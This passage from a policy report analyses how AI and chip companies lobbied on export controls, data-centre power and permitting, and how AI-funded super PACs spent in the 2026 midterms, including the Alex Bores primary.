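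The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence against the controls, because developers may choose a Chinese model for its price, and because no one can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had bought chips freely. Nvidia's argument about Huawei is stronger over a long period, since a captive home market helps a chipmaker. It is weaker if the next few years matter as much as Amodei believes, because extra chips would help Chinese developers immediately, while any benefit from keeping them dependent on Nvidia would come later and could disappear once Huawei caught up anyway.

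### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed in 2025, would have required Nvidia to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Huang called it "detrimental" to the United States. Nvidia led a campaign, with the White House's support, that kept the measure out of that year's defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

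Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. Nvidia reported almost exactly that amount for all its federal lobbying in 2025, so Banks was probably attributing the whole year's spending to this one bill.

Unlike Nvidia, some of its largest customers supported the bill. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported it and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Anthropic also supported the bill. Google and Meta had taken no position.

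That December, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with the government collecting a 25 per cent fee. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20 and only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review.

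### What the licensing records show

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish records of these decisions. Between December 2025 and May 2026 chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and Commerce had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the chips came from both companies. Half of the 150,000 chips approved for the internet company Tencent, for example, were Nvidia's.

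Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce answered that its January rule had added significant security requirements, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

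None of the approved chips had shipped as of May. A Commerce official told the committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. The records are therefore good evidence of what the government was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power China gained. With so few deliveries, nobody has really tested Nvidia's theory that H200 sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on it. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, about half of what the H20 alone had brought in during early 2025.

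### Megaspeed and the defence bill

US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of passing restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

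In October 2026 the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has told senators that he does not believe this and that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips. Both questions remain unresolved, but policy changed within weeks.

On 16 November Commerce issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule also required a licence when a Chinese company hires a foreign manufacturer to make advanced chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A week later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

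The Times report also revived three bills that Congress had been considering for months:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, Banks's successor to the GAIN AI Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely. The Standard describes it as giving Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track exported AI chips or monitor inventories of them.
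- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If negotiations failed to produce matching limits, the US would impose its own controls on foreign companies.

Supporters wanted to attach the bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in that bill because he wants the military funding. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he may not object to the main ban.

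Nvidia softened its position on 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify before House committees. It said it trusted Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on exports, and supported a law to back the new remote-access rule. In July it had warned that restrictions of this kind could have "a material impact" on its business. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Nvidia also claimed it had always supported "first and best access" to chips for customers in the US and allied countries. This claim is hard to reconcile with its campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have guaranteed American customers first access.

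Nvidia also said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where chips are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it already covers more than 100,000 chips, though cooperative customers are easier to track than smugglers.

### The December hearings

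House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than eleven hours on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang, and Mast thought Nvidia's controls were better suited to a maker of video game chips.

Nvidia's public position on how much smuggling mattered changed considerably after July 2025, when the company answered reports of planned Chinese data centres full of restricted chips by saying that smuggled chips were neither efficient nor cost-effective. On 3 December Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee and conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

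Banks asked Huang about the GAIN AI Act after Huang said the best chips should go to American companies. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details and did not recall calling it detrimental. Elizabeth Warren asked in her opening statement why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

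Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include all three chip bills in the defence package. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that Scott was the last leader whose approval the bills needed. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and both houses still had to pass it.

The length of the Blackwell ban was also unclear. Lau and colleagues described the ban in a revised draft as permanent, but Eastland put it at 18 months or more. Both described a ban on chips more advanced than the H200, so it might not stop a future administration from approving sales like those in Mast's records.

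Some of the language had already become milder. An earlier draft had banned equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised text would require them to get permission.

### What each company stands to gain

The companies' positions mostly follow their business interests. A dash marks a position that is not documented.

| | Commercial interest | Diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act | 2026 measures |
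|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips worldwide | Opposed | Opposed | Accepts "appropriate limits"; supports a remote-access law |
| Anthropic | Buys computing power; competes with Chinese models | Supported, with changes | Supported | Wants to block chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access |
| OpenAI | Buys computing power; competes with Chinese models; plans data centres abroad | Wanted to keep the tiers and admit more countries to the top one | — | — |
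| Microsoft | Buys chips for data centres in many countries | Opposed the country limits | Supported | — |
| Amazon | Buys chips for its cloud business and designs its own | — | Reportedly supported in private | — |
| Google | Buys chips for its cloud business and designs its own | Objected to the burden on cloud companies | No position in November 2025 | — |

Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule, which would have limited the data centres it could build abroad, but within nine months it supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put it ahead of Chinese customers in the queue for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could even gain from the MATCH Act, because China would find it harder to produce a competitor without modern chipmaking equipment.

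Anthropic would gain too, because Chinese models compete with Claude, often at much lower prices, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to American buyers. But Anthropic's position has carried some risk. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company two months before Amodei's remarks at Davos. Axios reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself in June 2026, and that the company's models went offline while it negotiated.

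The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the same one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, but their companies have taken different positions on chip exports. A company's products are a better guide to its position than its leaders' warnings about AI, but they do not explain every difference. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and face the same Chinese competitors, yet Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that his instinct was that chip controls do not work. OpenAI's plans for overseas data centres may explain part of that difference, and the rest may be an honest disagreement about whether China can be kept behind in AI.

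## Lobbying for electricity, permits and data centers

Developers need data centres to house advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. Companies that disagree about chip exports want much the same help from the US government with data centres.

### What a data centre needs from government

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) divides the construction of AI infrastructure into data centres, the power plants that supply them, and the transmission lines that connect the two. Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre to train a single model in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt, and no American nuclear plant can produce five.

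State and local governments decide what landowners may build. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve or host, which can take years. State regulators approve transmission lines, which since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average to complete. Utilities typically take four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection to the grid. Building the data center itself takes up to two years, so Anthropic calculated that one due to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026.

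### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House science office for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year (Lehane, 2025). It compared the 51 gigawatts the United States added in 2024 with China's 429, and Anthropic had made a similar comparison in a July 2025 report. Both companies overstate China's advantage, because much of the Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less electricity per gigawatt over a year than nuclear or gas plants can.

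The table compares the main requests.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New power | 100 gigawatts a year for the whole country | At least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028 |
| Tax | Extend a chip-factory tax credit to data centres, AI servers and grid equipment | No request |
| Public finance | Grants, loans or loan guarantees for makers of materials and grid equipment | Loan guarantees for makers of grid equipment; more lending for transmission from existing credit lines of $5.75 billion |
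| Land | Faster reviews for projects on federal land | Leases on military and Energy Department land |
| Environmental rules | Faster permits under the clean air and water laws; NEPA exemptions for projects with little impact | One advance NEPA review covering data centres in general; wider national security exemptions |
| Transmission lines | More federal power to approve lines that states hold up; regions share the costs | Federal approval in place of state approval; developers bear the costs |
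| Grid connection | Priority for data centres that can cut their use when demand peaks | Waits of two to three years; legal orders to utilities as a last resort |

The tax credit could have been worth the most to OpenAI and its partners. It covers 35 per cent of an investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). OpenAI put planned spending on its Stargate data centres at more than $400 billion over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been about $140 billion. The real sum would probably have been smaller, since the letter does not specify which data centre costs should count. Some of the money would also have gone to the partners that own the buildings.

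Anthropic asked for less money but more federal power over the states. It explained that building on federal land avoids state and local zoning and protects projects from other state restrictions. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a ban on state AI laws, and a month later his company proposed ways around state rules on land and power lines. The two positions are compatible if Amodei objected to the ban because Congress would put nothing in place of the state laws, since federal environmental review would still apply to the projects. But Anthropic evidently does not defend state authority as a general principle.

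Google made a vaguer request in 2025, calling for an "expedited effort to increase the capacity" of US energy systems, as quoted in the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*.

### The "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI sent its letter, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a public interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data centre chips. According to Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Altman, the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar answered, "Exactly."

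Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower cannot. Lenders then charge less interest, and taxpayers carry the risk. If the business succeeds, a guarantee can cost the government nothing, while a tax credit still costs it money.

Friar withdrew the remark that night. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

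In a post on 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter, which asked for guarantees for manufacturers and not for data centres, but less consistent with OpenAI's March 2025 submission. Warren points out that the submission had proposed "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. Altman also did not withdraw the request for the tax credit. OpenAI would have gained from cheaper transformers and subsidised data centres even without a guarantee in its own name.

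Warren's larger worry was that OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years and might fall $300 billion short. Her estimate is the commitments minus the revenue OpenAI expected from 2028 to 2033. It leaves out earlier revenue, which would narrow the gap, and staff and other costs, which would widen it. Her stronger point was that the companies depend so closely on each other that losses would spread if OpenAI could not pay. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips, and other partners had borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI.

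On 29 October 2026, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar and eleven other Democrats introduced a House resolution against bailouts. Its text (Casar, 2026) says Congress must refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or financial institutions that face insolvency because of the AI market, and must help the people harmed instead. Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar Senate resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

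The House resolution is not binding. It would also not affect most of the companies' requests, such as tax credits and faster permits, because a company does not have to be in financial trouble to receive them.

In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up approvals for data centres and power plants. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a "covert bailout", a term they borrow from the law professor Cheryl Block. Block applied it to help for distressed businesses that takes the form of looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition.

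The bill gives AI companies something they had asked for, and OpenAI had already endorsed an earlier permitting bill, the SPEED Act. But "bailout" is a misleading name for it, because it would apply equally to companies in no financial trouble. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters also include some climate advocates, who expect it to help solar and wind projects, while the Sierra Club and other environmental groups oppose it. The House has not yet voted on the bill.

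### Who pays for the grid

A utility normally recovers what it spends on the grid through its customers' bills. Suppose a new data centre needs a power line and a substation that cost $200 million, and the utility recovers this evenly over 20 years, or $10 million a year. (This ignores interest and the utility's profit.) The data centre uses a fifth of the utility's electricity, and a million other customers share the rest equally.

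- If the utility spreads the cost by electricity use, the data centre pays $2 million a year. The other customers pay $8 million, or $8 each.
- If the utility charges the data centre for the whole upgrade, it pays $10 million a year and the others pay nothing.
- If the data centre closes after five years, $150 million remains unpaid. Without a contract that makes the owner pay it, each of the other customers owes $10 a year for the next 15 years.

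Charging a data centre for grid upgrades does not protect households from every cost. If its demand raises the market price of power by a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $10 more. But a large customer that also contributes to the cost of existing lines can lower everyone else's bills.

Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that developers, not ratepayers, should pay for new transmission, and it has since pledged to fund grid upgrades, according to Construction Digital's *How Anthropic Funds Grid Builds for AI Data Centre Boom*. OpenAI made no such pledge in its October letter, but said it had designed its data centres to reduce their electricity use at peak times, which can make some upgrades unnecessary.

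President Trump has asked technology companies to sign a pledge to build or buy their own power supply, and CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* reports that major AI companies have signed. By July 2026 the pledge also covered 187 utilities, cooperatives and data center developers, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge as Congress Moves to Codify Protections*. The pledge is voluntary, so households cannot use it to recover their money if their bills rise.

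The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Anthropic listed in its lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026, would require states to consider a standard for customers that need at least 100 megawatts. Under the standard, these customers would pay the full added cost of the power plants, lines and other upgrades they require, even if they left early. States would have a year to start considering the standard and two years to decide, and could reject it.

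The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. An attempt to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent failed the next day. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill a "fraud" because it was voluntary, according to Financial Express' *Who pays for AI?*. Senator Martin Heinrich's rival bill, the GRID Savings Act, would require customers that use 150 megawatts or more to pay for the upgrades needed to connect them.

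Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, cites analysts who thought the House bill would "largely reinforce" charges that states were already adopting. A company that had promised to pay its own costs would therefore lose little by supporting the bill. Anthropic's position on transmission costs suggests that it favours the bill's aim, but it is unclear whether the company wanted the voluntary version or a binding one.

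Some states have gone further than either bill. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered agencies to withhold permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes an environmental study. POWER reports that fourteen states were considering bans or pauses at the time.

### Are the commercial requests more specific?

OpenAI's October letter sets a yearly target for infrastructure and names the tax credit, lending programmes and permits the company wants changed. For safety, OpenAI asks the government to encourage voluntary testing with CAISI, the federal testing body, and to reward companies that take part with protection from state frontier safety laws. It also asks for CAISI to be "fully" resourced but gives no budget.

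The most detailed safety requests in OpenAI's letter would remove obstacles to testing. For example, OpenAI asked for assurance that it would not need export licences for safety work on chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI proposed no new safety duty for developers and said federal rules "should not outpace" agreed standards.

The comparison supports the charge that OpenAI put commercial requests first in 2025. The White House had asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back, which partly explains the emphasis of OpenAI's letter. But OpenAI also used the letter to argue against early safety rules, not just for faster permits. Its June 2026 plan was more demanding, though it still set no size threshold.

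The charge is weaker against Anthropic. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* of March 2025 asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, but on the security of advanced AI agents it asked only for a study of what requirements might become appropriate. However, Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025, published the same month as the energy report, specified what developers would have to do. The energy report was nevertheless more practical for officials, because it identified powers the president could use without Congress.

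A company may make a specific request because the subject is easy to measure, not because it cares about that request most. Engineers can calculate how much electricity a data centre will use, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. Companies therefore have some excuse for being vague about safety tests, but not about simpler matters such as a reporting deadline or the size of the companies covered.

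The companies can also reply that infrastructure and safety rules are compatible. A government can approve a power plant quickly and still require tests of the models that run on its electricity. It can also inspect a data centre in Texas more easily than one abroad. Many data centres will mainly run existing models for customers, and Anthropic expected this use to take at least as much power as training.

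The reply is less convincing for the largest training sites, because these sites let companies build more capable models sooner. Anthropic planned for 5-gigawatt training runs in 2028, and in September 2026 its chief executive called for slower progress in capabilities. Both positions can be reasonable if binding safety rules are in force before the sites open. Anthropic wanted the sites' permits finished by 2026, but did not propose mandatory outside evaluation to Congress until June of that year.

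## Super PACs and campaign donations

Companies that lobby Congress, and the people who run or invest in them, can also spend money on congressional elections. Two networks of political groups spent money on the 2026 midterms mainly because of AI. Leading the Future wants one national framework in place of state AI laws and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Public First Action wants safeguards for the most powerful models and opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones.

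### How the networks are built

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake built up a very large fund, spent heavily against candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and supported friendly candidates in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Fairshake, according to The Intercept (2026), and is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, was once Fairshake's spokesman (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

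Like Fairshake, both AI networks have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Most of the amounts in this table come from the election filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

| Group | Type | Role | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects money and passes most of it on | $125 million, from Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders |
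| Think Big | Super PAC | Advertises to Democratic voters | $20 million from Leading the Future |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Advertises to Republican voters | $20 million from Leading the Future |
| Build American AI | Nonprofit | Campaigns on AI policy | Donors not public |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) group | Campaigns on AI policy and funds the three super PACs below | $40 million from Anthropic; most other donors not public |
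| Public First PAC | Super PAC | Supports both parties | $1 million from Public First Action, $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC | Supports Democrats | $15.4 million from Public First Action, $4 million from Public First PAC |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC | Supports Republicans | $7.9 million from Public First Action, $300,000 from Public First PAC |

The networks' advertisements seldom mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes this as another tactic from the crypto campaigns, which focused on whatever voters already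 cared about. The tactic may help candidates win, but their victories are then weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

Build American AI campaigns openly on AI. It has run advertisements asking Congress for a national standard, and it paid social media influencers to warn that China might win the AI race, according to WIRED (2026).

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors but reveal less about which firms they pay. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had each sent over 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026),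 which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that these payments had passed $30 million by late October. If the complaint is right, the public cannot see which firms made the advertisements or what each charged.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections. Many newspapers had assumed that the gift would pay for election advertisements, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In July, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate at any level of government.

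Anthropic therefore did not directly pay for the super PACs' advertisements, but its money probably helped them. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on campaigning by 501(c)(4) groups as less than half of a group's spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic, it would have to spend some of those donors' money on education. Transformer adds that the apparent backing of a rich AI company made the group look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected that impression.

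Public education can also look like campaigning. In one ad, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad included no voting instructions, tax officials might not count it as political activity.

Most of the donors who funded Public First's election work are unknown. Its three super PACs list $24.3 million from Public First Action, whose donors do not appear in the filings. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action said at the end of June it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so more than $60 million came from others. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's share of the $80 million at half, apparently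 by comparing Anthropic's later total with the June figure.

Amodei personally gave $1 million in May to Public First PAC, which can spend the money on campaigns (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

### OpenAI's position and Greg Brockman's gifts

OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded political committee. Its employees may donate as private individuals. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Brockman's largest previous political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

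No filing contradicts OpenAI's statement about its own money. OpenAI is less convincing when it presents Leading the Future as separate from the company. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, reportedly helped conceive the network. People in AI policy believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Brockman has linked the donations to OpenAI's mission, though he called that mission "bigger than companies".

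Brockman has also funded advocacy for positions that differ from OpenAI's. In May 2026, Build American AI backed an Illinois AI bill but objected to its mandatory third-party audits, warning that they could become "politicized or ineffective", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's federal plan, published the next month, included yearly audits. Legislators who hear from both OpenAI and a group funded by its president may reasonably wonder which position the company's leaders prefer.

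OpenAI employees questioned Lehane about the network at a meeting in May, and some gave money to the other side, Inc. (2026) reports. In September the Brockmans backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25 million, though the group kept their first $25 million. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Staff had warned that colleagues might leave for Anthropic, according to a Semafor report on leaked messages relayed by the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026).

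### Meta, Musk and other donors

Meta planned to spend its own corporate money on state elections, and by February 2026 it had announced $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the second as bipartisan and partly intended to counter state regulation of AI. Around the same time, Meta called California's SB 53 a step in the right direction, so its praise for one light law did not mean it had stopped opposing state rules in general. Both sums are plans, and actual spending may have differed.

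Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have corporate PACs that donate to federal candidates in both parties. Nvidia has none.

Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit, far more than either AI network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that roughly $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Musk runs xAI, but he also has rocket, car and social media businesses and strong views on many other subjects, so his donations are weak evidence of what xAI wants from AI policy.

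The same article puts Marc Andreessen's and Ben Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million, "primarily to GOP campaigns". The description of the Brockmans' giving is misleading if it refers to their two $25 million gifts, since one went to a network that supports both parties. The other gift, to MAGA Inc., was part of the $102 million that the committee raised in the second half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

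### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other, but they fought directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against him in December 2025, the same month OpenAI expressed support for his law.

The AI groups spent much more for Bores than against him. Think Big spent about $8 million against him, but the amount spent for him is less certain. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million, while Sledge counts $21.3 million from both networks together, which implies only about $13 million from Public First. NDTV Profit's figure may include the $1.7 million from Dream NYC, a separate super PAC, which would bring the total for Bores to about $15 million.

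Unusually, both sides mentioned AI. Think Big told voters that Bores had taken support from tech billionaires, including the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. It asked whether such a person should be "shaping AI safety for our kids", the Los Angeles Times reports. Public First's side presented Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of AI and written a law to hold large companies accountable.

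Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. WYSU (2026) notes that Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law but had not drawn the same attacks. So Leading the Future defeated the law's main author, but the winner was not an opponent of the law.

The result is weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher and Bores had led the polls together before the vote, other well-known candidates were running, and nobody can know how Bores would have done without either side's money. The choice of target is more informative, because attacking Bores made little sense if Leading the Future only wanted a friendlier vote from that seat. Lasher had backed the same law. The attacks make more sense as a warning to other legislators who might write AI bills.

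The warning provoked opposition to Leading the Future and lost it support from two donors. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger about spending against candidates who favour regulation. A new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, formed that month to oppose Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew his second gift in September, and in October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

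### Why the totals differ

Each network has claimed more money than its filings showed at the time.

| Millions of dollars | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the group's own account | 125 in 2025 | More than 80 by June 2026 |
| Raised, in election filings | 50.3 in 2025, main committee only | 24.3 passed from the nonprofit to its super PACs |
| Spent, in NDTV Profit's post-election report | At least 54 | More than 63, by the group's own count |
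| Spent on federal races, in filings to late October 2026 | About 34.8 | About 24.4 |

Leading the Future's 2025 fundraising claim probably included pledges, since later filings show about $125 million from its main donors. It also said it had $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026, more than its main committee had raised, so other parts of the network must have held some of the money.

News reports also differ on how much came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Reuters reported $50 million, and the Los Angeles Times reported $100 million. The higher figure fits Koltai's total of $125 million better, because subtracting the Brockmans' $25 million leaves $100 million.

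NDTV Profit's spending figure for Leading the Future is close to the $52 million that Koltai says its main committee had paid out. The gap between NDTV Profit's figure and the $34.8 million spent on federal races may therefore consist of running costs, spending on state races, late advertising and transfers that the affiliates had not yet spent.

The gap for Public First is larger, about $39 million. Nonprofits don't have to report issue campaigns in federal election filings, so much of the $63 million was probably spent on those campaigns. The gap is close to the amount Anthropic gave for public education, but no public record shows which donors funded which campaigns.

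### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 per cent) had won when NDTV Profit reported the figures, with two of its races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. These rates cannot show which network's money was more effective, because the networks backed candidates with different chances of winning.

A group's win rate depends partly on how safe its candidates' seats are. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and eight in evenly matched races. If its money has no effect, it can still expect about 43 winners out of 48, or 89 per cent. A second group, whose money also has no effect, backs seven candidates in safe seats and ten in evenly matched races. It can expect about 12 winners out of 17, or 69 per cent. A fairer test than the win rate would compare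 each group's wins with the number that independent forecasters expected before it spent anything.

Sledge used independent race ratings to sort the networks' spending and found that only 5 per cent, roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general-election races. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money in safe seats. It still had $34 million as of its latest filings.

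Leading the Future did badly in the close races. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, kept his seat by beating Scott Singer, a Republican. Think Big had supported Moskowitz in his primary, and Public First's side had supported Singer in the Republican one.

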